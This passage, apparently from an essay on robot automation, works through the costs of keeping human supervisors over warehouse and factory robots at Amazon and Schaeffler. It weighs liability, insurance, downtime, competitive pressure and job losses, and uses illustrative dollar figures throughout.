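Individual projects have had mixed results. In October 2025, Amazon presented Blue Jay, a system that coordinates several robot arms. According to an update to *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna* (Greenawalt, 2025), Amazon had stopped using it by February 2026 but kept the underlying technology. In August, GeekWire reported that the company planned to more than double its robotic arms during 2026. It also described a Business Insider report on a project to build "fully automated" delivery stations. Workers at current stations sort most parcels by hand. Amazon called the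 details of the Business Insider report inaccurate.

### What it costs to have nobody who can step in

Staffing one supervisor's post day and night costs about $263,000 a year at $30 an hour. The post pays for itself if the supervisors prevent one accident every ten years that would have cost more than $2.6 million.

Part of that cost could be *liability*, the duty to pay for harm to others. McKinsey lists liability among the issues buyers of humanoids must settle before the robots work without fences. A company may find it easier to show that it took reasonable care if a trained person could have intervened. But if the company gave one supervisor 200 robots and no time to look at them, that could be evidence that it knew supervision was necessary and didn't provide enough.

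Insurance gives companies mixed incentives. A hall without people should have fewer claims because nobody can be injured there. But The BOSS Magazine's *Lights-Out Manufacturing Is a Game-Changer for Production* points out that a small fire, which a worker could put out with an extinguisher, can spread if nobody is there. Insurers also have few humanoid accidents on which to base their prices, so a company that supervises its robots well may not yet get a lower premium.

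Downtime is a more immediate reason to keep people. If a faulty update stops 50 robots that cost $20 an hour each, the company loses $1,000 an hour, not counting the cost of late orders. A supervisor who restores the previous version two hours sooner than an on-call engineer would saves $2,000, enough to employ her for about 67 hours.

Quality mistakes can cost even more because the robots keep working. A robot with an 84-second cycle that loads the wrong bracket makes about 340 bad parts in an eight-hour shift. If each costs $20 to fix, the total is about $6,900. The supervisor costs $240 for the same shift, so she pays for herself if she prevents one such loss every 28 shifts. A contact sensor or an inspection station may be a cheaper way to prevent losses from errors that engineers have foreseen. The case for a supervisor therefore depends on the errors they haven't foreseen and on whether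 she has enough time to find them.

The way a company measures success can discourage it from keeping people in charge. *1,000 humanoid robots. 1 factory* (Koetsier, 2026) reports that Hexagon Robotics, which plans to supply up to 1,000 humanoids to Schaeffler, names cycle time and human intervention as the two metrics it cares about most. A drop in interventions is a good sign if it means the robot gets stuck less often. But if the count includes cases where a supervisor chose to correct the robot, a site can improve its score by discouraging supervisors from stepping in. Companies should count the two kinds of intervention separately.

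### Competition from firms that use fewer people

Amazon's methods may spread to its competitors. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, told the Times that once Amazon works out how to automate profitably, "it will spread to others, too". Karen Weise, the Times reporter, said in WFAE's *Amazon wants to use robots to avoid adding over 500,000 new jobs* (2025) that rivals would feel pressure to invest faster. Amazon has also told shareholders that it will explore building robots for other companies.

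Competition puts little pressure on a company to remove its last supervisors, because a rival with none saves only 60 cents per robot-hour compared with a company that has one for every 50 robots. But a rival that drops approvals on a busy line could save $25 per robot-hour, and one that keeps people out of the robots' way might save $9. Competing companies are therefore likely to reduce the number of decisions people make, and the time they have for each, well before they remove the last supervisors.

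A company that cuts supervision too far can also look successful for years, because serious accidents are rare. If one happens every 20 years, cutting one post saves the company more than $5 million in wages before it has to pay for an accident. By then, the managers who made the decision may have left, and careful competitors may have copied them. Injured workers bear costs that never appear in the company's accounts. Legal duties on every competitor and liability for the full harm would reduce the advantage of taking such risks. Without these measures, prudent companies have good financial reasons to keep supervisors but weaker reasons to give them enough time.

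### A few supervisors or many jobs

A company can keep people in control without keeping everyone employed, and doing so costs far less. Shreveport has about 1,000 robots and 2,000 employees. With one supervisor for every 50 robots, it would need 20 on duty at a time. Covering every hour of the week takes at least 4.2 people per post, so it would employ about 84 supervisors, or 4% of its current staff.

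According to the Times documents, automation let the site employ a quarter fewer workers than it would otherwise have needed. If the present workforce of 2,000 reflects that reduction, automation replaced roughly 670 jobs there. Shreveport also has more than 160 robot technicians, far fewer than the number of jobs replaced. They earn at least $24.45 an hour, while ordinary hourly pay starts at $19.50.

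Amazon's managers emphasise the new work that automation brings. *Amazon just might replace 500,000 humans with robots* (Nusca, 2025) quotes the company's chief roboticist, Tye Brady, promising that "we will never run out of things to do for our employees". *Robotar dominerar på Amazons lagergolv* (Stenlund, 2026) summarises a Business Insider visit to a site in Tracy, California, where automation had brought more monitoring, maintenance and troubleshooting and had not yet made the staff redundant. But *Amazon’s HR Leader On How Robots Will Work With Humans* (Koetsier, 2026) notes that automation may reduce future hiring, even though Amazon's leaders say people will always be crucial. These claims can both be true, because a warehouse may always need some people but only a few.

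Job losses can also leave a plant with no experienced workers to promote. Schaeffler still had the worker who used to carry the baskets, who became a supervisor when Digit took over the task. Later supervisors would need manual practice, but paying someone to cover while a supervisor loads by hand for half an hour would cost only $15 per shift, or less than 4 cents per robot-hour across 50 robots.
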